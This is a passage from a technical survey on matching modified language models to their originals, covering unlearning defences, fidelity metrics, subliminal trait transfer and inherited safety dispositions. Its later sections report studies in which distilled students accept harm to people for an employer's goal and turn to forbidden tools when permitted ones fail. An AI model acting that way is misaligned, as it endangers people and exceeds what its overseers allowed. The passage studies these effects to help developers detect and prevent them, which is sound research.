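| 0.3 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 78.9 | 85.2 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 9.7 | 11.3 |

With the old reference, stronger protection against recovery reduced new learning. The updated reference lowered recovery by about as much while keeping new learning above the undefended model's 82.0 at every weight. Across three unlearning methods, two question sets and two models, the full method lowered recovery by an average of 28.8 points and raised new-task accuracy by 3.5.

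The defence is still far from complete for some methods. After RMU, the Qwen3-4B model recovered to 53.0 instead of 89.1. The models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and each unlearned model needs its own rehearsal. The study tests training that rehearses a later change, whereas an ordinary matching loss applies only until the developer releases the model. Such a loss doesn't actively reverse later learning, and the results don't show that it makes a lightly modified model harder to fine-tune.

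A developer who first teaches a model new facts and then removes one behaviour should usually move the reference too, matching the second stage to the model that already has the facts. Matching to the original model would push the new one to forget those facts wherever the matching text involves them. Guo and colleagues likewise used the fine-tuned model as the target for SQL.

The "mean teacher" method, which Tarvainen and Valpola introduced in 2017 and Klochkov applies to unlearning, moves the reference continuously. After each update, the reference's weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ shift slightly towards the modified model's weights $\theta$:

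$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1 - \epsilon)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon\,\theta.$$

With a moving reference, each step only has to stay close to a recent version of the model, so large changes remain possible if they happen slowly. One variant made a model worse at answering questions about the text it was meant to forget, without badly lowering the benchmark's measure of what it should retain. The model's MMLU score also fell, which that benchmark doesn't measure. A small loss against a moving reference doesn't limit the total drift, so a developer still needs a frozen copy of the original to measure how far the model has moved.

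## How close the match gets

A developer has to compare the finished copy with the original on new inputs to learn how faithful it is, because a low matching loss during training doesn't show this. Stanton and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers, in a setting where copying should have been easy. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could have copied the teacher perfectly by arriving at the same weights. It was also trained only to match the teacher's predictions, not the correct labels.

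### Identical networks that disagree

Copying worked with a very small network. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwriting, on 200 images of digits. They then trained a second network of the same design to match the first one's predictions on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough images, the two networks gave the same top answer on more than 99 per cent of test digits.

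ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, did much worse on the CIFAR-100 photographs. As the researchers added computer-generated pictures to the training set, the student's agreement with its teacher on test photographs rose but stayed below 80 per cent. With few extra pictures, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as agreement rose. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network, closer copying slightly raised the student's accuracy instead.

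In the control runs, students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first teacher's own students did, so much of the agreement didn't come from copying.

Doubling the student's depth added only 2 to 3 points of agreement, so its size was not the main problem either. Students with another architecture, VGG, agreed with their teachers on at most 85 per cent of test photographs, and agreement on ImageNet was between 80 and 90 per cent. A student that classified film reviews as positive or negative agreed with its teacher on 86.5 per cent of them, which is not high when there are only two possible answers.

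### More data and longer training

Stanton and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that the training pictures were too limited, since many different networks can match a teacher on those pictures and differ from it on others. If so, more varied pictures should improve the match. They used an ensemble of five networks as the teacher and tried rotations, colour changes, generated pictures and blends of two photographs. Blended photographs at temperature 4 gave the best result, 86 per cent agreement on test photographs, but ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature already gave 84.5 per cent. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers reduced agreement.

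The teacher had also been trained on the same pictures as the student, and its predictions on memorised pictures might be unusual. To check this, the researchers split the training set in half, trained the teacher on one half and trained students on either half or on both. Students trained on the half that the teacher had not been trained on copied it more closely but were less accurate. The best agreement was still only about 85 per cent.

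The other explanation, that training failed to reach a good match even on its own data, turned out to be the main problem. With 50,000 generated pictures, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on 95 per cent of the pictures it had trained on. When the researchers combined rotations, flips and colour changes, agreement fell to 60 per cent. More varied pictures provide more information about the teacher but are harder to fit.

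For a cleaner test, Stanton and colleagues used a 20-layer network with ordinary crops and flips. They replaced its batch normalisation, which stores running averages that can make two networks with identical weights give different predictions. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95 per cent of the training pictures. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, agreement was 83.3 per cent. The last 4,000 passes added only about 2 points, and switching to Adam, another common optimiser, made the match worse.

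### Where the weights start

The experiment that matters most for modified copies changed only the student's starting point. Stanton and colleagues mixed the trained teacher's weights with random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}.$$

The student's starting weights were a mix of random weights and the teacher's weights, with $\lambda$ as the teacher's share. When $\lambda$ was 0.25 or less, training ended at a poor solution clearly separate from the teacher's. At $\lambda = 0.375$, the student's agreement with the teacher on the training images jumped to nearly 100 per cent, and it stayed there for larger values.

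The loss has local minima of different depths, and the one that training approaches depends on the student's starting weights. A student that starts far from the teacher approaches a different minimum from the teacher's, and more training only brings it closer to that minimum. If the student starts close enough, it approaches the teacher's minimum, where the loss can reach its lowest value.

Starting a student from the teacher's weights doesn't help it match the teacher unless those weights have been trained. Students that began from the teacher's untrained initial weights agreed with it on 77.1 per cent of test photographs, compared with 77.2 per cent for students that began from unrelated random weights. The KL divergence was about 0.84 nats for both groups. Sharing the initial weights only made the students' internal vectors slightly more similar to the teacher's.

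Later studies found similar results. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* covers more than 4,000 image, sound and text models, and its main experiments started students from the same untrained weights as the teacher. The students were often only marginally more similar to the teacher than controls that had no access to it. Where they did become more similar, agreement rose most on inputs that the teacher got wrong. This may be partly because the controls already agreed with the teacher on most of the inputs it got right, which left less room for improvement there. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), identical students also never reached full agreement.

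### Which copies start close enough

A lightly modified copy starts with the original's trained weights plus a small change, which is like having $\lambda$ near 1 in the mixing experiment. The original's weights would give a perfect match on the matching text, and they are only a short distance away. The threshold of 0.375 comes from a small image classifier and would probably be different for a language model, but it suggests that a copy can be damaged a lot before it leaves the favourable region.

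Some evidence suggests that language models stay in one low-loss region through much larger changes. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) mixed the weights of base models, which have only learned to predict text, with those of versions trained further to follow instructions or reason. They tried different proportions and found no sharp rise in the loss between the two. Such training changes a model far more than removing one habit should. Developers can run the same check on their own copy by mixing its weights with the original's in several proportions and measuring the KL divergence of each mixture. A sharp peak between the two would mean that the modification had moved the copy into a different low-loss region.

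Heavy pruning is different because once half the layers are gone, there may be no setting of the remaining weights that reproduces the original, so even perfect training would leave some divergence. Replacing a layer with one that has random weights causes another problem, since that part of the model starts at $\lambda = 0$ even if everything around it is intact. Training each replacement to imitate the old part first, as in Puzzle, should bring the assembled model closer to the original, though Puzzle's 51-billion-parameter model still had a KL divergence of 0.08 nats after 45 billion tokens.

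Starting far from the target model may be less of an obstacle for language models than for image classifiers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. The KL loss tended towards zero for both. This seems to conflict with the image results, but the text may have constrained the students better, and an average loss that looks close to zero is a weaker test than agreement on every prediction.

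When Lee and colleagues retrained both students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model relearned it much faster. Its outputs had come to match those of a model that had never learned Korean, but its weights had kept some of the old knowledge. Keeping knowledge that the matching text doesn't cover is an advantage when the goal is to preserve the original model, but a serious problem when the goal is to delete a capability.

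### The divergence that remains in language models

Matching can bring a lightly modified model very close to its original. Xin and colleagues stored a 49-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format, then repaired one copy with ordinary next-token training and another with KL matching. They compared both copies with the original on about 8 million tokens of held-out text.

| Model | KL divergence from original (nats) | Next-token loss |
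|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.408 |
| 4-bit, next-token training | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| 4-bit, KL matching | 0.004 | 0.416 |

The second copy is nearly 80 times closer to the original than the first, even though its next-token loss is slightly higher. The first copy had become a different model that predicts the text as well as the original does.

Not every model that starts near the original gets this close to it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* describes 320-step runs that started a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model near its original and trained it to match. The trained models stayed between 0.02 and 0.1 nats away on evaluation text with every version of the loss tested. Rounding differences alone can separate two runs of the same model in 16-bit arithmetic by about 0.001 nats, so a copy at 0.004 nats has little room to improve.

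Even a very close copy changes some tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a compressed copy on 6,531 tokens of its own answers. The two models chose the same top token at 98.1 per cent of positions. Both models read the same preceding text at every position, so the test couldn't have shown errors compounding, although the paper concludes that they don't because the changes were spread evenly through the answers. With changes at 1.9 per cent of positions, a long answer will probably contain at least one, and after the first the two models are writing different answers.

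The number of changed top tokens also falls more slowly than the KL divergence, roughly in proportion to its square root. Felicio compared Gemma 3 models trained for low precision with copies that were only rounded. Training cut the KL divergence to between 29 and 57 per cent of the rounded copies' level, but it cut the share of changed top tokens only to between 55 and 77 per cent of their level. If the same relation held for Xin and colleagues' copy at 0.004 nats, between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of its top tokens would differ from the original's.

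### Answers that flip while accuracy holds

On a benchmark, these differences appear as answers that flip between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that when they removed the last layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model one after another, flips on MMLU rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed, while accuracy barely changed. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that require several steps of reasoning, 12 to 30 per cent of answers flipped in some compressed models. Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43 per cent on MMLU.

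Small models are especially prone to changing their answers when compressed, even when their overall score barely moves. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 49.6 per cent on four multiple-choice tests. An 8-bit copy scored 49.5 per cent but changed 5.0 per cent of the answers. A copy with about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8 per cent, but 15.8 per cent of its answers differed from those of the 8-bit copy.

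In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public test results for compressed models and their originals. The typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None set a tolerance in advance or came with the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim.

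To support a claim of equal accuracy within a margin $m$, Singh recommends a paired test, which compares the two models question by question. If the true accuracies are equal and a share $d$ of answers flips, a test with an 80 per cent chance of success needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\,\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

questions. On MMLU, where 14 per cent of answers typically flip, a margin of 2 points takes about 2,200 questions and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. Passing this test still doesn't make a copy faithful, because it only limits the difference between flips in the two directions. Someone who cares about fidelity should report the flips themselves.

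Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If $F$ answers out of $N$ flip and a share $f$ of those flips are improvements, then

$$\text{copy's score} = \text{original's score} + \frac{F\,(2f-1)}{N}.$$

Across 28 compressed copies of one model and 41 of another, copies with a higher KL divergence scored worse, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from chance. Median KL divergence, 99th-percentile KL divergence and top-1 agreement were no better at ranking the scores of these close copies. KL divergence still tracked how many answers had flipped, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, so it is a reasonable guide to which close copy is most faithful, but not to which will score highest.

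### Final-layer similarity across model sizes

Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely models of different sizes matched the original they were made from. They removed every other layer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model but kept the last layer, which left 2.7 billion parameters. They trained this smaller model on a billion tokens with next-token loss, KL divergence and a cosine loss at every layer. They then put back groups of the original's layers to make models of several intermediate sizes without further training.

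The training text affected how closely the final layer's vectors matched the original's. Training on half general text and half worked mathematics gave the highest cosine similarity at nearly every size, and mathematics alone came second. Inserting the chat model's layers into a small model that had learned to copy the base model, rather than the chat model, gave the weakest match, especially at the smaller sizes.

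These differences largely didn't show up in multiple-choice tests, where most of the training methods, including training on general text alone, gave similar scores. But when the models had to write out answers, the small and medium ones trained only on general text failed badly.

Training on the cosine loss alone gave about the same benchmark results as training on all three losses together. This is closer to Puzzle's results than to the near-chance scores that Ryskulov and colleagues reported. Zhou and colleagues' small models kept the original's width and unembedding matrix, and putting original layers back repairs part of the damage directly. Zhou and colleagues averaged their similarity scores over whole tasks, so the scores can't show whether a model differs greatly from the original at a few positions.

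### Rare departures behind a small average

Suppose two modified models each have an average KL divergence from the original of 0.01 nats over 1,000 positions. The first diverges by 0.01 nats at every position. The second matches the original exactly at 998 positions and diverges by 5 nats at the other two. A divergence of 5 nats can mean that the original was almost certain of a token and the modified model gives it a probability of 0.7 per cent. If that token is the "not" in a safety instruction, the second model is much more dangerous.

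| Measurement | Small errors everywhere | Two large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average total variation | about 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 99th-percentile KL divergence | 0.01 | 0 |
| Largest KL divergence | 0.01 | 5 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}_t = \tfrac12 \sum_v |p_t(v) - q_t(v)|.$$

Total variation is 0.156 in the tea example. Felicio recommends it for estimating how many top tokens have changed. Across the models in Felicio's study, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and 95 per cent of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. Total variation works better than KL divergence for comparing results on different texts. But it can't exceed 1 at any position, so two very bad positions in a thousand barely change the average. The second model in the table looks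 far more faithful by this measure.

Real divergence is often concentrated like this. Felicio measured the concentration with the ratio

$$J = \frac{\text{average of } \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}_t}},$$

which is 1 when every position has the same divergence and falls as a few positions come to dominate. It was 0.75 on ordinary text and 0.38 on school arithmetic, where most tokens are nearly certain. The two-error model in the table has a $J$ of about 0.04. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) lists the tokens that changed least when its models were compressed, and they are mostly digits, brackets and other mathematical formatting. A long solution full of such tokens can bring down the average while the model changes at the few points where it decides what to do next.

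The simplest remedy is to record the divergence at every position and examine the 99.9th percentile, the maximum and the passages where the largest values occur. Detecting rare errors takes a large test, because if a developer checks $n$ independent passages and finds no serious departure, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean passages therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one passage in 400.

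It also helps to separate harmless changes from serious ones, because many top tokens change where the original's two highest probabilities were nearly equal. Felicio proves that a top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between those two probabilities. If they are 0.95 and 0.02, a change requires a total variation of at least 0.465. Counting changes only at positions with gaps this large would pick out the second model in the table. *TempQuant* similarly splits the total divergence between tokens whose ranking changed and tokens whose ranking stayed the same.

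Forward KL divergence can understate the error when the modified model sometimes writes a word that the original almost never would, even at the position where this happens. Suppose the original gives nearly all its probability to one next word, while the modified model gives that word 95 per cent and the other 5 per cent to a word that has a one in a billion chance under the original. The forward KL divergence is only 0.05 nats, but the reverse is 0.84. A developer should measure both directions, particularly after training that might have introduced a new behaviour.

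Averages over all topics can also hide changes. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu and Semenova (2026) tested three language models under 11 compression methods and found that the overall score for social bias could stay stable while scores for different demographic groups shifted greatly in opposite directions. Reports should therefore give the divergence separately for each kind of prompt that matters, including refusals, other languages and unusual formats. Some of the test text should also come from the modified model, because the original's answers may never lead to the situations where the modified model goes wrong.

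These checks apply only to the copy the developer tests. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) found that students trained separately from one teacher's sampled answers can differ substantially from each other. Passing the checks on one training run is weak evidence that the next run will pass, so the developer should repeat the measurements on the exact weights that users will receive.

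## What close matching costs on new inputs

A perfect copy of a model gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. If the original scores 80 per cent on a test and the modified model answers 5 per cent of the questions differently, the modified model must score between 75 and 85 per cent. Closer matching narrows that range, so it rules out large improvements as well as large losses.

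Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove that under some conditions the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement. They consider a student that learns a yes-or-no task from a weaker teacher's predictions. Let $g$ be the true probability of "yes", $p$ the teacher's and $q$ the student's. Suppose that the student can represent $g$, that it can also represent any blend of two predictors available to it, and that training finds the predictor with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Then

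$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The last term is the student's remaining disagreement with its teacher. The student improves because it cannot represent some of the teacher's errors. A modified copy that can reproduce its original exactly has zero disagreement at its best fit, so the guaranteed improvement is also zero. The theorem's conditions rarely hold for a whole neural network, but the result shows why a student's limitations can sometimes help it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives an earlier version of the theorem for regression.

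### Weaker, equal and better students

A student much smaller than its teacher usually cannot reach the teacher's score. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models on their own answers to mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher scoring each token. The teacher solved 59.5 per cent of problems in a single attempt without a separate reasoning phase.

| Student | Single attempt, before (%) | Single attempt, after (%) | Solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts, before (%) |
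|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.7 | 54.9 | 73.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 29.4 | 44.0 | 64.6 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.8 | 32.8 | 51.2 |

Most of the gain came from problems that the student could already solve occasionally. When the models reasoned at length before answering, training also made the students run on without finishing their reasoning. The smallest student finished in 61 per cent of its responses before training and in 2 per cent late in training. The teacher gave a high probability to stopping where a student already stopped, but along a typical response that ran on, that probability never rose above about one in ten million. The students therefore got almost no signal about where else to stop. A lightly modified copy starts with the original's stopping behaviour, so this failure should be less likely.

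A student the same size as its teacher can match it but often doesn't, and Stanton and colleagues found that such students sometimes outscore their teachers. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023), Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues compared students' and teachers' individual predictions in image and text classification. The student was often less sure than the teacher where the teacher was unsure, and in most of the text tasks it was more confident than the teacher where the teacher was confident.

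Nagarajan and colleagues explain this with linear regression, where gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Suppose the teacher stops training when it has learned 90 per cent of a strong pattern and 50 per cent of a weak one. A student that starts from zero weights and trains on the teacher's predictions for the same time learns 90 per cent of the teacher's 90 per cent, or 81 per cent of the strong pattern, but only half of the teacher's 50 per cent, or 25 per cent of the weak one. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, the student generalises better than the teacher. A copy that starts from the teacher's weights doesn't get this benefit, because its matching loss is already zero.

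If the aim is to surpass the original, the target itself has to change. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use a third model $r$, such as the student before training, and aim for

$$\log q = \lambda \log p + (1-\lambda)\log r + \text{constant}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary matching. A larger $\lambda$ sets a target beyond the teacher, further along the direction from $r$ to $p$. For example, if the better of two possible answers has a probability of 50 per cent under $r$ and 80 per cent under $p$, $\lambda = 1.5$ sets a target of 89 per cent. The method produced a 4-billion-parameter student that outscored its teachers, which were versions of the same model with extra training in mathematics or programming. It assumes that this kind of extra training moved the teacher in a good direction. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that even a step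 towards a better teacher can make a student worse, and proposes weighting the teacher's choices by how much each would help the student.

### Agreement and performance in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether students that imitate their teachers more closely also perform better. They used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and larger teachers from the same family. The 19 tasks comprised six of mathematics, eight of common sense and five of instruction following. They compared three methods:

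- training on answers that the teacher wrote
- reverse KL divergence
- a mixture of fixed text and the student's own text, with a blend of forward and reverse KL

The table shows the average improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks.

| Student | Mathematics (%) | Common sense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.4 | 3.5 |
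| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The three methods did about equally well on mathematics and common sense. A stronger teacher didn't reliably produce a better student, but using a teacher that hadn't been fine-tuned on the task could lower the student's performance by up to 40 per cent.

Students that agreed more with their teachers did not perform better. On the six mathematics tasks, the rank correlation between agreement and performance ranged from −0.09 to −0.63 and was statistically significant on only two. On common sense tasks, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. Similarity between the students' and teachers' written reasoning did not predict performance any better, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.30.

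The negative correlations are weaker evidence against imitation than they seem. Ramesh and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.66 between "student performance" and student size, which makes sense only if performance here means improvement over fine-tuning. If the correlations with agreement use the same measure, student size could explain them. A large student may agree with its teacher because both are usually right, which leaves the student little room to improve.

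They also added random noise to the teacher's logits. With a standard deviation of 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter student lost 3.6 per cent of its mathematics performance. With a standard deviation of 5, the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter student fell from 55.9 to 5.9 per cent. The student clearly depends on the teacher's signal, even though closer imitation doesn't predict a larger gain. Small errors partly cancel over many positions. But in a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises at least one token's logit by around 20, which is often enough to give a random token the highest logit.

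The study measures imitation in two ways, but a matching loss optimises neither. "Top-1 agreement" is the share of questions with the same final answer, not the share of positions with the same top token. Fidelity is a BLEU score, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. As a check, Ramesh and colleagues also used sentence embeddings to compare the meaning of whole answers, and the results correlated with the BLEU scores at 0.97. But BLEU and the embeddings both compare texts that the models wrote separately, so one different token early on can change everything after it. The evaluation settings suggest that the models sampled their answers, in which case even a perfect copy would score below 100. Two models can also write the same text with very different confidence. The study shows that students can improve without reasoning like their teachers, but it did not measure KL divergence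 on shared text, and none of its students began as a copy of its teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Matching can also transfer traits that never appear in the matching text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

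A short calculation shows why models with similar weights are prone to this. Let the modified model have weights $\theta$ and the original $\theta + \Delta$, with $\Delta$ small. On a given text, the two sets of logits differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the slope of each logit with respect to each weight. One gradient step on half the squared logit error, with step size $\eta$, changes the modified model's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The dot product of this change with $\Delta$ is

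$$\Delta^\top\,(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the modified model away from the original, whatever the text is about. Suppose a developer has trained a copy to stop flattering users and then matches it to the original on cookery recipes. The difference $\Delta$ includes the removal of flattery, so matching on recipes can bring some of the flattery back. The guarantee covers $\Delta$ as a whole, not each part of it, so the flattery may not return in a particular case. But the developer should keep the loss that removes flattery active during matching and measure flattery again afterwards.

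Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the effect over many training steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no meaning and trained a teacher on only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The matching gradient was only very slightly aligned with the gradient for digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the aligned component from every update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the matching loss fell just as before. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the matching loss whether a trait had passed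 from teacher to student.

Matching hidden states can transfer traits too. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a squared-distance loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to match the final hidden states of a teacher model with a preference for cats on lists of numbers. Even when the loss covered only 500 of the 3,584 coordinates, the student named cats in about 88 per cent of its answers, compared with the usual 3 per cent.

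Researchers disagree about how much transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a digit experiment like Kitkana and Arora's, Li and colleagues found that transfer failed completely when the student started from different weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that language models don't need a shared start, although it helps greatly when the student sees only sampled numbers. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students acquired more of the teacher's preference than any control, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and read their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

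With reverse KL over the full vocabulary, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. One reason is that the trait is partly visible in the teacher's probabilities. The biased teacher ranked tokens related to its animal among its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the unbiased model, even on text that never mentioned the animal. Removing animal names from a loss that used only the top ten tokens sharply reduced the transfer but didn't end it. So filtering the matching text isn't enough if the loss still includes the unwanted tokens.

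*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect occurs only when developers train a small adapter instead of all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found it in a small model when all the weights were trained.

The same effect is useful when the traits are wanted. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a random neural network with 420 parameters, a skill no model could have learned from ordinary text. They then trained copies of the teacher's starting model on lists of words and everyday instructions, after removing all digits and any words related to the task. A copy trained to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27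 per cent for a simple linear formula. A copy trained on the words the teacher wrote explained 0 per cent.

This may be why matching on one narrow text can restore abilities that the text doesn't use, as in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with a single calculus problem. But the experiment only partly restored the skill, so matching on broad text is still safer.

Matching can also keep a model from picking up new traits, if the frozen model doesn't have them. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on arithmetic solutions from teacher models that loved a particular animal, and added a KL loss against each model's clean original. They kept the weight of that loss at 1 for a third of the training and then lowered it to zero. The average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 0.85 points, compared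 with 3.32 without the KL loss. Arithmetic performance still improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without it. Applying the KL loss early worked better than applying it late.

Kitkana and Arora found that the same schedule mostly delayed the transfer in their digit network, where accuracy still reached 49 per cent. The student acquired the trait as the KL loss faded, so lasting protection may require keeping some of that loss until the end of training.

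### Imprinting: a teacher's attitude to harm

More serious dispositions than animal preferences can spread in a similar way. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used only 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. On a test where a model must choose between its employer's objective and human safety, the unmodified teacher avoided harm in 50.6 per cent of cases, the harm-accepting copy in 24.9 per cent and the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3 per cent. General ability and refusal of harmful requests did not change significantly.

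Each teacher then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers that contained no harmful requests or refusals, and trained students with different base models on these answers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31.0 per cent of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 58.7 per cent after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28.1 and 51.5 per cent. A second pair of teachers, built from a Mistral model, had weaker and less consistent effects.

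The students in these runs learned from text. In a further experiment, which was closer to matching, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only supplied scores for a reverse KL loss. The gap was smaller but still significant, at 28.4 versus 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 33.4 versus 42.5 per cent for Granite.

Part of the effect came from the 2 per cent of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the loss closed 29 per cent of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and 59 per cent for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap.

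Tang and Yen then gave the students safety training. Fine-tuning on safety data made them less safe, but preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, worked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each student avoided harm.

| Student | Teacher | Before safety training | After safety fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 |
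| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 |

Preference training raised harm avoidance in all four students, but those with the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower. The gap shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. If a disposition can pass between model families through correct science answers, a copy matched directly to its original will very probably keep the original's dispositions. A developer should examine the original before using it as a target, because later safety training may not fully correct what the copy inherits.

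### Safety and robustness outside the matching text

A small average divergence can hide large differences on rare kinds of prompts, and it does not limit divergence on prompts outside the test. Attackers look for such prompts. Close matching also preserves the original's weaknesses, since a prompt that draws a harmful answer from the original will also draw one from a perfect copy.

Safety results after distillation vary with the test, so one kind of safety test is a poor substitute for another. Tang and Yen's students differed in their attitude to harm, but their refusal of openly harmful requests did not vary consistently with the teacher. In a test where an AI agent's permitted tools keep failing, students of the harm-accepting teacher more often turned to a forbidden tool when its name was openly harmful. The results were less clear when the tool's name sounded harmless. Budathoki and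 colleagues found that even the prompt template could determine how much refusal a student lost.

Most of this evidence comes from students that learned from a different model. Guo and colleagues matched a copy to its own safe original and restored its refusals, but their training text included harmful prompts. None of these experiments ran the test a developer would most need before relying on matching to preserve safety, which is to match a lightly modified copy of a safe model to the original on harmless text alone and then attack it.

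### When inherited errors are the aim

Much of the case against close imitation assumes that the student should be as accurate as possible. That is usually the aim in compression, where a student that corrects some of its teacher's mistakes is a success. Someone who removes one behaviour from a finished model wants the rest to stay the same, including the mistakes. Users may have learned to work around those mistakes, and developers may have built filters and tests for them. New mistakes would get past those filters, even if the modified model made fewer mistakes overall. A researcher studying the effect of a behaviour also needs a copy that differs in nothing else, because any other difference could explain a change in the results.

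Inheriting the original's errors is still a problem when they are dangerous, as when the original accepts harm. Loosening the match is a poor remedy, because it lets the model drift without controlling the direction. Felicio's two pruned Gemma models were equally far from their original but moved in opposite directions on arithmetic. It is better to treat a known fault as a second behaviour to change, with its own training text and test, and to keep matching the original everywhere else.
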